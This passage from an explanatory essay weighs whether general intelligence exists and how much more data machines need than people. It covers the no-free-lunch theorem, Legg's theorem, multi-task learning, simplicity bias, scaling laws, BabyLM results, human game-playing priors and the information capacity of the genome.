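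Fewer than one in 500,000 strings of any given length can be shortened by even 20 bits, because there are too few short programs. Almost all possible worlds are therefore noise, in which a learner can't use the past to predict the future, and an average that weights every world equally consists mostly of these. Our world is very different, since real text, photographs and recordings compress well. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the problems people care about share a lot of structure, and that a preference for simple answers is enough for learning on simple data.

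The theorem therefore rules out a learner with no assumptions, but it is equally compatible with a learner that assumes only that the world is fairly simple and one that needs thousands of assumptions about particular subjects. So it provides little support for the ensemble hypothesis, although people often cite it against general intelligence.

### LeCun and Hassabis on general intelligence

In December 2025, two prominent people in AI argued publicly about whether general intelligence exists. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports his argument that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. He gave the example of chess, which people play worse than machines because they lack the memory to search through many lines of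 play.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in what it learns, as the no-free-lunch theorem implies. But he called brains and large pre-trained models approximate Turing machines, and said that such an architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also found it remarkable that brains which evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess.

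LeCun and three co-authors answered in February 2026 with *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They define universal intelligence as acting intelligently in all computable environments, and take Hassabis to mean by general intelligence the ability to adapt to any computable task given enough resources. They deny that people have either. Even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, they argue, its limited memory, time and attention let it handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They add that a learner with finite energy has almost none for each task if it divides that energy among infinitely many. They think different AI systems should handle tasks such as protein folding and folding laundry.

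The argument from the number of possible problems has the same weakness as the equal weighting in the no-free-lunch theorem. Nearly all possible functions are noise with no rule to learn, so failing to learn them is little evidence of specialisation. The energy argument rests on the assumption that each task needs its own share of effort. But Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure, though they warn that it can hurt when the tasks compete for the same parts of a model.

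Hassabis's argument is also weak as a claim about intelligence. The compact hypothesis requires efficient learning, and showing that a system could learn something with unlimited time and data doesn't show that it could learn it efficiently.

The two positions are closer on practical questions than the exchange suggests. Goldfeder and colleagues want to judge AI systems by how fast they learn new tasks. They also accept the "bitter lesson", AI researcher Richard Sutton's observation that methods which make good use of more computation tend to beat methods with built-in expert knowledge. They expect that engineers will need less and less knowledge of proteins to build a protein-folding system, but that the system will still benefit from training on proteins alone. That expectation is compatible with a simple learning method. They express their ensemble view elsewhere, when they claim that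 fast adaptation requires a hierarchy of different models because the brain is "a system of systems".

### Legg's theorem

Hassabis's claim that one architecture could learn anything computable also faces a mathematical obstacle, which Legg, his DeepMind co-founder, had described years before. Legg considers predictors with unlimited time, memory and data. He defines a predictor as learning a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes on it, and shows that for every computable predictor there is a computable sequence on which all its guesses are wrong. He constructs this sequence by running the predictor, writing down the opposite of its guess, showing it the result, and repeating.

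The program that does this consists of the predictor's code and a few extra instructions, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor. A predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must therefore have a complexity of at least about n itself. If it were much simpler, the sequence that defeats it would be among those it is supposed to learn. Random guessing doesn't avoid the problem, because the program can always choose the bit to which the predictor gives the lower probability. Solomonoff induction avoids this limit only because no program can compute its guesses and output the opposite.

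A Turing machine can run any program it is given, but no computable learner can find the right program from data for every computable sequence. Hassabis's statement is true of running programs but false of learning in Legg's sense.

The theorem places only a narrow limit on the claim that a short program suffices for intelligence. A ten-kilobyte script, like the one that trains a small GPT, is about 80,000 bits long. Without outside information, such a script can't learn every sequence with a complexity of a million bits, but it could still learn a great many of them. Legg's example is a predictor that always answers 0, which learns any sequence that ends in an endless run of zeros, even if a million random bits come first. A slightly longer program can learn any repeating pattern, however long the pattern is. A sequence is certain to defeat a learner if it is designed to contradict the learner's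 prediction at every step. Weather and grammar don't behave like this, though an opponent who could copy a game-playing program and study its responses might come close.

Legg also shows that a predictor need not be much longer than the theorem requires. His predictor stores one number, the count of programs up to n bits long that keep producing output forever. It runs all programs up to that length side by side until that many have produced enough bits, then predicts using the output of one that matches the data. The method takes a few lines to state, and the stored number accounts for almost all of the predictor's length. A predictor can therefore be complex in Legg's sense and still use one non-composite method, as the compact hypothesis requires. The theorem constrains how much information a powerful predictor contains more than how many methods it uses.

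Some of that information could come from pre-training. A trained model's description includes its training text, so the limit on short predictors doesn't apply to it. But the text may not contain the information that a given new sequence requires. Legg proves that there are sequences only a complex predictor can learn, and that the predictor can't get the extra information it needs from observing the sequence.

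### Learning several related tasks

Information from one task can also help with others. Jonathan Baxter worked out in the 1990s how much this might help, though his papers reached public archives later. In *Learning Model Bias*, Baxter (2019) considers a learner that faces many tasks that share an internal representation, a way of processing the raw input that is useful for all of them. In face recognition, for example, recognising each person is a separate task, but every task benefits from the ability to pick out eyes, noses and outlines.

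When a learner studies n such tasks together, the number of examples it needs for each grows in proportion to

a + b/n.

Here a is the number of examples needed to learn one task when the representation is already in place, and b is the number needed to learn the representation. With invented values of 50 for a and 1,000 for b, learning a task from scratch takes 1,050 examples, while learning one with the representation already in place takes 50.

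| Tasks learned together | Examples per task | Total examples | Total if learned separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,050 | 1,050 | 1,050 |
| 10 | 150 | 1,500 | 10,500 |
| 100 | 60 | 6,000 | 105,000 |

After training on enough tasks, the learner can keep the representation and learn a new task from the same family with about 50 examples. That figure understates the data needed because it leaves out the earlier training.

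*Theoretical Models of Learning to Learn* (2020) shows that these figures are upper bounds, which never rise with the number of tasks and at best fall in proportion to 1/n. *A Bayesian/Information Theoretic Model of Bias Learning* (2019) notes that, without a matching lower bound, the formula alone does not show that joint learning needs fewer examples than separate learning. It also shows that the advantage disappears if the learner already knows the true prior, because it then has nothing left to learn from what the tasks have in common.

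The learner also needs a suitable range of representations to choose from. In *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (2011), the designer fixes this range in advance. If none of the representations suits the tasks, more tasks won't help. Treating too many tasks as related can make learning worse.

The b in Baxter's formula could stand for a few principles or a huge body of knowledge, so we again have to test how widely one representation is useful. Suppose the 100 tasks in the table fall into ten families that have nothing in common, so the learner needs the 1,000 examples separately for each family. It then needs an average of 150 examples per task instead of 60, and the first task in an eleventh family would take as many examples as the very first task did. Under the compact hypothesis, we should expect few such fresh starts, even in unfamiliar subjects.

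### Do neural networks prefer simple functions?

Solomonoff induction gives more weight to simpler explanations by definition. Neural networks have no such rule in their design, but there is evidence that they have a similar bias.

A task with seven yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no answer has 128 possible input combinations, so there are 2^128 possible functions from inputs to answers. If a learner sees the correct answers for half of the combinations, 2^64 functions still fit. Averaged over all of those, no prediction about the other half is better than a coin toss. A large enough network can represent any of these functions, so something must lead it to ones that also work on new cases.

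Valle-Pérez and colleagues looked for this preference in untrained networks by setting the weights at random and examining which function each network computed. As *Do Quantum Neural Networks have Simplicity Bias?* (2024) recounts, the random networks showed a clear bias towards simple functions, which are so few that they would almost never appear if all functions were equally likely. The researchers argued that this bias allows networks to generalise, since real datasets are highly structured and simple functions are more likely to fit them.

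A bias toward simple functions has to be strong to help. The number of possible functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of description, so complex functions will dominate unless the probability of each one falls about as fast. Solomonoff's weights fall at this rate. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) argues that neural networks have a comparable bias.

This is moderate evidence that general learning needs few built-in assumptions. The same broad type of network works on images, text and games, and a general preference for simple functions would help explain why engineers don't need to build in a separate theory of each. But the evidence from random networks comes from small logical functions, which are very different from writing a legal brief.

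Researchers also disagree about where the bias comes from. Some find that with the usual training method, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce error, networks learn simple functions first and more complex ones later. Others explain generalisation without any special contribution from that method, which would make the network's design the main cause.

The rules that are simple for a network may also differ from those that are simple for a programmer. One line of code can check whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, but standard networks have great difficulty learning this rule from examples when the string is long. The network's design affects which rules are simple for it, much as the choice of machine does in Solomonoff induction.

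A preference for simple functions can also lead a network to the wrong answer. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) cites the finding that image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, tend to rely on texture. Making them rely more on shape improved their accuracy and robustness. Classifying by texture may be a simple rule that works on most training photographs, but it fails on a cat-shaped statue or a cat in unusual light.

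Above all, the bias doesn't explain how much data a network needs. It affects which function the network learns among those that fit the examples, and a simple but wrong function may fit a few examples. If the correct function is complex, as it presumably is for a language with its vocabulary, idioms and references to the world, the network needs enough data to rule out all the simpler ones.

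## How much more data do machines need than people?

Comparisons between people and machines usually divide the amount of data a machine trained on by the amount a person has encountered in life. For language, published ratios range from about a thousand to about a million, partly because training sets have grown. The rest of the spread depends on what each comparison counts and on whether the person and the machine end up with the same abilities.

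### Words

The largest ratio comes from Dwarkesh Patel's *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026). Patel assumes that a person hears and sees about 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million words over the roughly 100,000 waking hours between birth and adulthood. Frontier models, the most capable ones at any given time, train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times the human figure, and 200 trillion is a million times.

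Another common figure for a child's exposure to language is 100 million words by about age 12. The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition to train language models on about as much language as a child meets, uses the same number as its limit. Warstadt, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, put the gap at 1,000 to 10,000 times, but they were describing the competition's first round in 2023, when training sets were smaller. The LessWrong essay on the sample-efficiency gap gives 15 to 40 trillion tokens for leading models with published weights, which is 150,000 to 400,000 times the child's total. The child's total is also rough. The essay cites an estimate that children under four hear a few million adult words a year, which would add up to tens of millions by age 12, and the competition's organisers rounded up.

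None of these ratios strictly measures sample efficiency, because they don't hold the level of performance fixed. A frontier model can answer questions about tax law in dozens of languages, which a 12-year-old can't do. Much of the extra text supplied that knowledge, so dividing the totals exaggerates how much text a model needs to learn what the child knows. Patel would reply that the gap persists after a broad education. A trained programmer doesn't need a hundred teachers to learn one more language, while AI companies still buy large amounts of expert work to teach a model each new skill.

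### Driving and games

Patel assumes a teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive. According to the LessWrong essay, Waymo's self-driving cars have driven about 200 million miles, and Tesla's customers have covered about 10 billion miles using its supervised self-driving software. The table converts these distances to hours at an assumed average of 30 miles an hour.

| | Waymo | Tesla |
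|---|---|---|
| Hours driven | 6.7 million | 333 million |
| Multiple of 20 hours' practice | 330,000 | 17 million |
| Multiple of 16 years awake plus 20 hours | 70 | 3,600 |

In the last row, all of the teenager's waking hours, about 93,000, count as relevant experience. Patel also counts all waking hours and still finds a difference of at least 1,000 to 10,000 times, which is close to the Tesla figure but far above Waymo's.

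Fleet mileage is a poor measure of training data, though. Much of it comes from finished software driving, and engineers needn't train on every mile. But Waymo also trains its software on billions of simulated miles, which the table leaves out. The standards differ too, since a new driver needs only basic competence to get a licence, while a company's software must cope with rare emergencies across a whole fleet.

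Byrnes's point is that no known algorithm could turn a childhood like the teenager's into driving skill, and counting those earlier years doesn't answer it. The essay attributes much of the remaining difference to the small computer in the car. Tesla's current computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at four bits each. The brain has thousands of times that many synapses, the connections between neurons. Both companies already train their software inside learned simulations of the road, so the lack of a world model can't explain the difference.

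Totals for game-playing programs need similar care. The LessWrong essay calculates that the StarCraft II program AlphaStar learned from about 18 years of recorded human games and then 13,300 years of play against itself. The essay gets the second figure by multiplying 12 learners by 25,000 new steps a second for each, 0.37 seconds of game time per step, and 44 days of training. That total covers a league of learners that practised against one another, so each had about 1,100 years of play, while a person can become competitive in less than a year.

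### What a child sees

Words are a small part of what a child takes in. In 2024, Yann LeCun estimated that about 1,150 terabytes of data reach a child's brain through the eyes by age four, assuming 2 million nerve fibres that each carry 10 bytes a second over 16,000 waking hours. A language model trained on 10 trillion tokens, at two bytes each, gets 20 terabytes. By this count, the child has taken in about 57 times as much data as the model.

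The LessWrong essay corrects several of these assumptions. In 2006, Koch and colleagues measured signals from guinea-pig retinas and estimated that a human retina sends about 10 million bits a second through a million fibres. That is 10 bits a second per fibre, whereas LeCun assumed 10 bytes, or 80 bits. The two eyes also see mostly the same scene, so the essay counts both together as providing 1.2 times the information of one eye. The table applies both sets of assumptions to a 12-year-old.

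| | LeCun's assumptions | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Bits per second per fibre | 80 | 10 |
| Fibres, after allowing for overlap | 2 million | 1.2 million |
| Waking seconds to age 12 | 200 million | 200 million |
| Total | 4,000 terabytes | 300 terabytes |
| Multiple of 40 trillion tokens of text (80 terabytes) | 50 | 4 |

Text also compresses well. At about four bits of information per token, the 40 trillion tokens compress to 20 terabytes, and the corrected visual total is 15 times as large. But the visual figure doesn't account for repetition over longer periods. It includes every bit a child receives from looking at the same bedroom wall each night, though the child learns very little from most of them.

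The result depends heavily on the unit. Patel estimates that a person's senses and language together supply tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. He gives no derivation, but 100 billion tokens would be about 280 for each waking second. At four bits per token, the corrected retinal rate equals 3 million tokens a second. A frontier model therefore gets perhaps a thousand times as much data as a person by Patel's estimate, but less than a child by the retinal rate. Byrnes adds that a fair comparison should also include the images that frontier models train on, which the text totals leave out.

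Patel and Byrnes both raise the stronger objection that people born blind are generally as intelligent as anyone else. Byrnes extends this to deafblind people. Patel adds that deaf people who communicate only through signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words. Neither cites studies, but the observation about blindness alone makes it hard to attribute human intelligence to the quantity of visual data.

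The strength of the objection depends on how much data the other senses carry. Byrnes thinks, without having checked, that vision supplies over 99% of sensory data. If so, a blind child receives at most about 3 terabytes by age 12, far less than the text a frontier model is trained on. By the essay's guess, hearing, touch, balance and the sense of body position might together double the visual total, in which case a blind child still receives hundreds of terabytes. The objection also doesn't settle whether a little contact with the physical world, through any sense, teaches something that text teaches slowly.

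### How much would a larger model save?

Larger networks usually need less data to reach a given level, so the brain's size might explain some of its efficiency. We can estimate how much from a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, its data or its compute. The best known comes from a 2022 DeepMind paper by Hoffmann and colleagues, usually called Chinchilla after the model they trained:

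loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain with unlimited size and data, and the researchers fitted A, B, α and β to their results.

Suppose a company has a fixed amount of computation and divides it between N and D in the way that gives the lowest loss. The formula then tells us how much data it could save with an unlimited number of parameters:

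1. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so increasing N by 1% means cutting D by about 1%.
2. The first change lowers the size term, A/N^α, by about α% of its value. The second raises the data term, B/D^β, by about β% of its value. At the best division these cancel out, so α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β.
3. The size term is therefore β/α times the data term, and together they equal (1 + β/α) × B/D^β.
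4. With unlimited parameters the size term disappears. The data term can grow to (1 + β/α) times its old value without raising the loss.
5. The data term grows by that factor when D shrinks by a factor of (1 + β/α)^(1/β).

The original exponents, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, give a data saving of a factor of about 8.5. A corrected fit that Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024, with α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, gives about 7.1. The same reasoning gives the saving for a finite increase in model size.

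| Increase in parameters | Data saved, original fit | Data saved, corrected fit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 times | 4.5 times | 4.1 times |
| 100 times | 6.0 times | 5.3 times |
| 1,000 times | 7.3 times | 6.3 times |
| Unlimited | 8.5 times | 7.1 times |

Patel rounds the limit to about 10. He assumes the brain has 100 trillion synapses and a frontier model has about 5 trillion parameters. If each synapse counts as one parameter, the brain is 20 times as large, which would reduce the data it needs by a factor of about four. A ratio of 500,000 would still be over 100,000 after that reduction. He concludes that people are on a different scaling curve.

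The limit applies only to models that split their training compute optimally between parameters and data. A model with 5 trillion parameters and 100 trillion tokens is close to optimal, since it has the 20 tokens per parameter that Chinchilla recommends. But developers train some smaller models on 2,000 tokens per parameter, because small models are cheaper to run. In such a model the size term is much larger than the data term, and by the corrected fit, unlimited parameters would cut the data needed to reach the same loss by a factor of about 160. If driving follows a similar law, the small computer in a self-driving car could be a large part of the reason it needs so much data.

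The formula may not apply to brains. It describes one type of network trained in one way, and it fails even for that type when the network is very large for its data. *Pre-training under infinite compute* reports that with only 200 million tokens and the standard training recipe, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. With a better recipe, larger models did better again, but loss then fell with an exponent of 1.02 as model size increased, three times Chinchilla's 0.34. If changing the training settings can alter the exponent this much, there is little reason to expect a brain to share it.

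Nobody knows how many parameters are equivalent to one synapse. The LessWrong essay cites work in which an artificial network needed five to eight layers to imitate a detailed simulation of a single neuron. Byrnes has argued that much of this biological detail may do nothing useful, just as a transistor works as a simple switch despite its complicated physics.

Loss is a poor measure for people. According to the essay, even language models from 2022 predicted text better than people do, so by this measure people never reach the models' level, let alone with less data. Patel's conclusion that people learn in a different way may well be right, but we can't use the formula to measure how different the two ways are.

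### Training on limited text

BabyLM allows a fairer test because it fixes the amount of text and then measures performance. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes the latest completed round, whose main track allowed 100 million words and, in most cases, ten passes over them. One test, BLiMP, uses pairs of sentences that differ in a single point of grammar, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model succeeds on a pair if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability. Some of the competition's models did about as well on BLiMP as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta trained on trillions of tokens. On GLUE, a set of tests of reading and inference, they all scored below both Llama and people.

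No 2025 entry in the main track beat GPT-BERT, the previous year's winner, which the organisers had retrained under the new rules. The best version of GPT-BERT averaged 43.5 across the tests, and the best entry averaged 36.6. Some entries in the ten-million-word track did beat their baselines.

Children also see what people are talking about and get responses when they speak, but so far neither has given models much of an advantage. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) reports that no entry trained on images beat the baselines, and no entry that learned by interacting with another model beat those in the main track. The image result is only weak evidence against explaining the gap by the senses, because the image track had just one entry in 2025 and the organisers suspect that the ready-made image features they supplied held models back. Many teams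 also tried to imitate a child's progress from simple sentences to complex ones, but the best results came from changes to the network's design or to what it learns to predict.

Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*, are more sceptical. They find that models trained on child-like data generally score below people on grammar, and that making the text more child-like has mixed effects. They also doubt that the training resembles childhood. Only about 10% of the training text used by the 2024 competition's winner was the kind of speech addressed to children. Ten passes over 100 million words also amount to a billion words of exposure, while a child hears each sentence once. The organisers argue that people can return to memories of what they have heard, but Bazin and colleagues think this needs justification. Even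 so, models can learn a lot of grammar from child-sized data. Rozner, Weissweiler and Shain (2025) found that models from the 2024 competition had learned diverse constructions, including hard ones.

Other researchers have asked how far extra computation can make up for a lack of text. The simplest method is to train on the same text repeatedly. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, cite an earlier finding that up to four passes are almost as good as fresh text, and that the benefit of further passes fades rapidly after about 40. *Pre-training under infinite compute* shows that too many passes can make the network worse at predicting other text, because it starts to fit accidental details of its training text.

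The remedy there was to penalise large weights, up to about 30 times as strongly as usual. The researchers then trained several networks on the same text from different random starts and averaged their predictions. (Such a group is called an ensemble, but this is unrelated to the ensemble hypothesis, since every member learns the same thing by the same method.) The 5.17-fold data saving mentioned at the start is an extrapolation to an unlimited number of networks of unlimited size. The best system they actually trained, five networks with 1.4 billion parameters each, achieved a 3.75-fold saving.

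These experiments used 200 million tokens, which happens to be Patel's figure for a person at adulthood. With the standard recipe, the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 43 equally likely next tokens. By extrapolation, the best recipe would reduce this to 24. With unlimited text, the fitted curves level off at about 7. So extra computation closes a useful part of the gap caused by limited text, but on a logarithmic scale most of the gap remains.

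The same methods produced a larger saving in mathematics. Researchers trained an already pre-trained model on 4 billion more tokens of mathematical text. It did better than the same model given 73 billion tokens with default settings, which they reported as a 17.5-fold saving. With 4 billion tokens, smaller batches and repeated passes alone raised average accuracy from 30.6% to 35.8%, before the researchers averaged any networks. Better settings would probably have improved the 73-billion-token run too, reducing the ratio.

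Another way to get more from a fixed collection of text is to have a model write new documents based on it. Yang and colleagues first found pairs of related documents in a collection of 10 billion tokens, such as two discussions of the same subject. They trained a model to write the second document of each pair from the first, then used it to produce 75 billion tokens of new text. They then compared three models, each of which processed 200 billion tokens in training. The first, with 3 billion parameters, was trained on the real and artificial text together, the second on only the real text, repeated 20 times, and the third on 20 times as much real text.

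The third model's accuracy on the questions was 5.54 percentage points higher than the comparison model's, and the model with artificial text scored 2.32 points higher than the comparison model. Artificial text provided 42% of the benefit of having 20 times as much real text. In a larger experiment that started with 50 billion tokens, the share was 48%, but there the third model had less than ten times as much distinct real text. The method worked even though about 15% of the artificial documents in the smaller experiment contained factual errors, compared with 2% of real ones.

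These techniques are general improvements to learning and use no rules about grammar or any other subject. This is mild evidence that part of the gap comes from the learning method rather than from missing knowledge of particular fields. But a factor of four or five is small next to a ratio of 100,000, and most of the data savings require a lot of computation.

### What remains of the gap

The gap looks very different once we fix the level of performance. The best models come close to much larger ones at choosing the grammatical sentence of a pair after about ten times a child's exposure to language, or the same amount as a child if repeated passes don't count. Byrnes would count repeated passes because, he argues, a person replaying a memory is mostly not attending to the outside world, so replay replaces new experience rather than adding to it.

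In-context learning shows a larger gap. A 12-year-old can pick up the rules of a new card game from a few examples, but Charpentier and colleagues found that models trained on 100 million words couldn't reliably learn from examples in the prompt. They cite research in which the structures needed for this, called induction heads, formed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. That is roughly 20 to 50 times the number of words a child hears, and the ability is only starting to appear at that point. These figures come from standard networks and training methods, and another design might need less data.

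When the comparison includes everything a teenager has experienced since birth, machines need somewhere between 70 and a few thousand times as much data to learn to drive, with large errors possible in both directions. Most of the original ratio came from ignoring what the teenager had learned before the first lesson. There is no similar estimate for the broad competence of an educated adult. To make one, researchers would have to find out how much data a model needs to match an adult across many subjects, excluding the data that taught it things the adult doesn't know.

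Even these smaller gaps need an explanation. People might have a better general learning method, or they might inherit structure that makes certain things easy to learn, and data totals alone can't distinguish these explanations. A more direct test would train a machine on a record of what one child saw, heard and did, and compare the machine's progress with the child's. BabyLM has taken a step towards this, for words alone, by requiring teams to submit copies of their models at regular intervals during training so that researchers can make that comparison.

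## How much of human learning speed comes from prior knowledge and inherited structure?

People who try an unfamiliar video game already know a lot about it. They expect keys to open doors, spikes to hurt, and things that look alike to behave alike. Researchers have measured how much this knowledge helps by hiding the cues players rely on and by building similar knowledge into a machine.

### Removing what players know

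Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, designed a game in which a figure climbs ladders between platforms, avoids spikes and a pink monster, picks up a key and takes it to a door. They told players to use the arrow keys and finish as quickly as possible, but didn't tell them the goal. They made other versions by changing how the game looked or how its ladders worked, while keeping the layout and the shortest route the same. A different group of 120 people played each version.

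| Version | Minutes to finish | Deaths | Game states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of key presses | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Plain coloured blocks replace objects and ladders | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Pictures mislead, such as ice cream in place of spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
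| Empty space looks solid, and no two platforms or ladders match | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Plain blocks hide among many decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All the visual cues about objects are missing | 20 | 40 | about 27,000 |

In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door, but with plain blocks only 42 of the 120 players did. Turning the whole game on its side, so that things fell sideways, had a smaller effect. Players took close to three minutes, and reversing the arrow keys had about the same effect.

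Dubey and colleagues conclude that general assumptions, such as that distinct objects are worth investigating, matter even more than specific knowledge about keys and ladders. This would fit the compact hypothesis, because a few general assumptions take less space to describe than a long list of facts. But the ranking depends on how one measures the effect. Hiding what the objects were behind plain blocks multiplied the original time by 2.4, and adding decoys to the blocks multiplied it by a further 1.8. The decoys added more minutes, but the loss of specific knowledge caused the larger proportional slowdown.

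Players took about eleven times as long to finish the game with every object cue removed as they did to finish the original. The real slowdown was probably larger, because many people gave up, even after the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25, and nobody could play for more than 30 minutes. Many of those who finished said they could do it only by memorising the game.

The researchers used a learning agent to check whether the altered games were simply harder to see. The main game was too difficult for the agents of the time, so they used a smaller one and an agent with a curiosity bonus, an extra reward for reaching situations that it predicts badly. Hiding the meaning of objects, the objects themselves or the difference between solid and empty space had no significant effect on the agent. When matching things no longer looked alike, it needed nearly twice as many actions. Its convolutional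 network applied the same pattern detectors across the whole image, so the agent had a built-in assumption about visual similarity too.

On the smaller game, people needed about 3,000 actions, or 6,500 when the pictures gave no clues. The agent needed about 4 million in both cases, even averaging only its successful runs. If people kept up their rate of about 3,000 actions a minute, they took about 60,000 actions in the 20 minutes they spent on the game without object cues. The agent used over 60 times as many on the smaller, easier game. This comparison is rough, and game-playing agents have become much more efficient since 2018, but hiding the cues removed only part of the human advantage.

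Prior knowledge can also be a handicap. In another small game, the researchers put a princess in plain view and hid extra rewards in empty space. Thirty people went straight to the princess, which ended the game, and a player that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

### An agent with built-in ideas about objects

Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, took the opposite approach and gave a machine some of the assumptions that people bring to a game. Their agent, EMPA, starts with the idea that a game contains several kinds of object and that objects of one kind behave alike. Some may move by themselves, and some may chase or avoid others. Events such as pushing or destroying happen only when objects touch, and the player wins or loses when no objects of a certain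 kind remain. EMPA has to find out which kinds do what:

1. It considers possible sets of rules and scores each by how well it explains what has happened so far.
2. It looks for kinds of object that it has never seen touch, and plans a route that will bring them together.
3. It uses the best-scoring rules to imagine the results of different actions, and favours plans that win, reach a useful subgoal or bring it closer to one.

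With ten kinds of object, EMPA has more than 3.6 × 10^37 possible sets of rules, but about 125 well-chosen yes-or-no questions would be enough to identify one, because 2^125 is about 4 × 10^37. As with Solomonoff induction, a system can learn quickly when it starts with most of the description of what it has to learn.

The researchers compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games, with 20 people playing each. All the games showed plain coloured blocks, so neither EMPA nor the people could use pictures as clues. Efficiency was measured by combining how many levels a player completed with how few actions it took. EMPA came within a factor of ten of human efficiency on 79 games, and did better than people on about two-thirds of them. Double DQN, a standard deep-learning agent that starts with no knowledge of objects, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000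 times less efficient on 22. In one game, the player has to push boxes into holes to clear a path to a key. EMPA completed all five levels in under 1,000 steps, while Double DQN needed 250,000 for the first two and did not complete the rest within a million.

EMPA had considerable help. It received a list of the objects and their positions, which people had to work out from the screen. It also described each game's rules in a subset of the language the games were written in, so it could nearly always express the correct rules. The 90 games were variations on 27 originals. Tsividis and colleagues say it is an open question whether the approach would work as well in worlds that fit the agent's assumptions less closely. *Synthesizing World Models For Bilevel Planning*, which describes a successor to agents of this type, says the earlier agents' rule languages are restrictive and their planning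 methods don't scale.

Both studies show that a few assumptions about objects can save a lot of practice, but neither shows that people's advantage comes only from prior knowledge. Dubey's players still had their usual expectations about gravity and arrow keys, and knew that games have goals, so their remaining advantage over the agent could come from this knowledge or from a better way of learning. EMPA differs from Double DQN in its method as well as its knowledge. Double DQN explores at random and adjusts its network a little at a time, while EMPA compares whole explanations and plans its own experiments. When the researchers kept EMPA's assumptions about rules but made it explore mostly at random, it failed on many games. But its experiments also depend on knowing that the world consists of objects, so we can't fully separate the effect of its method from the effect of its knowledge.

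It is also unclear where people got these assumptions. Dubey and colleagues cite research suggesting that babies expect objects to move as connected wholes by two months, group things by similarity at three to five months, and recognise individual objects quickly and accurately at 18 to 24 months. If babies learn these things from experience, much of an adult's head start comes from earlier learning, and we would still have to explain how babies learned so fast. If babies inherit them, part of the head start comes from evolution.

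### What fits in a genome

On one view, a toddler who recognises dogs after meeting only two benefits from the millions of dogs that earlier generations met. That experience can affect the child's inherited brain structure only through DNA, which can hold about 750 megabytes. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, and each takes two bits to record because it is one of four possibilities, for a total of about 6 billion bits.

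| | Information | Multiple of the genome |
|---|---|---|
| Human genome | 750 megabytes | 1 |
| Model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each | 2 terabytes | 2,700 |
| Brain with 100 trillion synapses, at one bit each | 12.5 terabytes | 17,000 |

These comparisons overstate how much of the genome is available to specify the brain. Much of our DNA has no known function, and the rest is also needed to build the liver and the immune system. Some animals do have genomes large enough to list every connection between their neurons. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, so a complete table of which connects to which takes about 90,000 bits, and its genome can hold about 200 million. The human genome has less than one ten-thousandth of a bit for each synapse in the brain.

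Evolution can't have given people a separately chosen strength for each synapse, or a store of facts as large as a frontier model's. Most of the detail in an adult's brain must come from experience, chance, or rules that apply to many connections at once. This is a strong argument against treating evolution as the human equivalent of pre-training.

The size of the genome is a much weaker argument against a strong prior, because how much data a prior saves doesn't depend on how many bytes it takes up. The language in which EMPA describes rules would easily fit into a megabyte, and the agent used it to learn some games thousands of times as efficiently as Double DQN. If DNA could store such assumptions as compactly as computer code does, the genome's 750 megabytes could hold hundreds of sets of them, each for a different kind of problem. The size of the genome is therefore compatible with both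 the ensemble hypothesis and the compact one.

DNA encodes assumptions only indirectly, by guiding how cells grow and connect. *Encoding Innate Ability Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2023) notes that simple growth rules can produce the repeated circuits found in the retina and visual cortex, but can't directly specify how a spider builds a web or why a rat fears the smell of a fox. To find a more powerful code, the researchers compressed the weights of trained artificial networks into a much smaller "genome", then used it to generate the starting weights of a new network. The later version of the work, *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, reports that for several standard types of network, the weights could be compressed by several orders of magnitude and the new network would still perform almost as well before any training as the fully trained original. A small genome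 can thus carry specific abilities as well as general ones. But the experiments used artificial networks on test problems, and we don't know how well real growth rules could compress a comparable skill.

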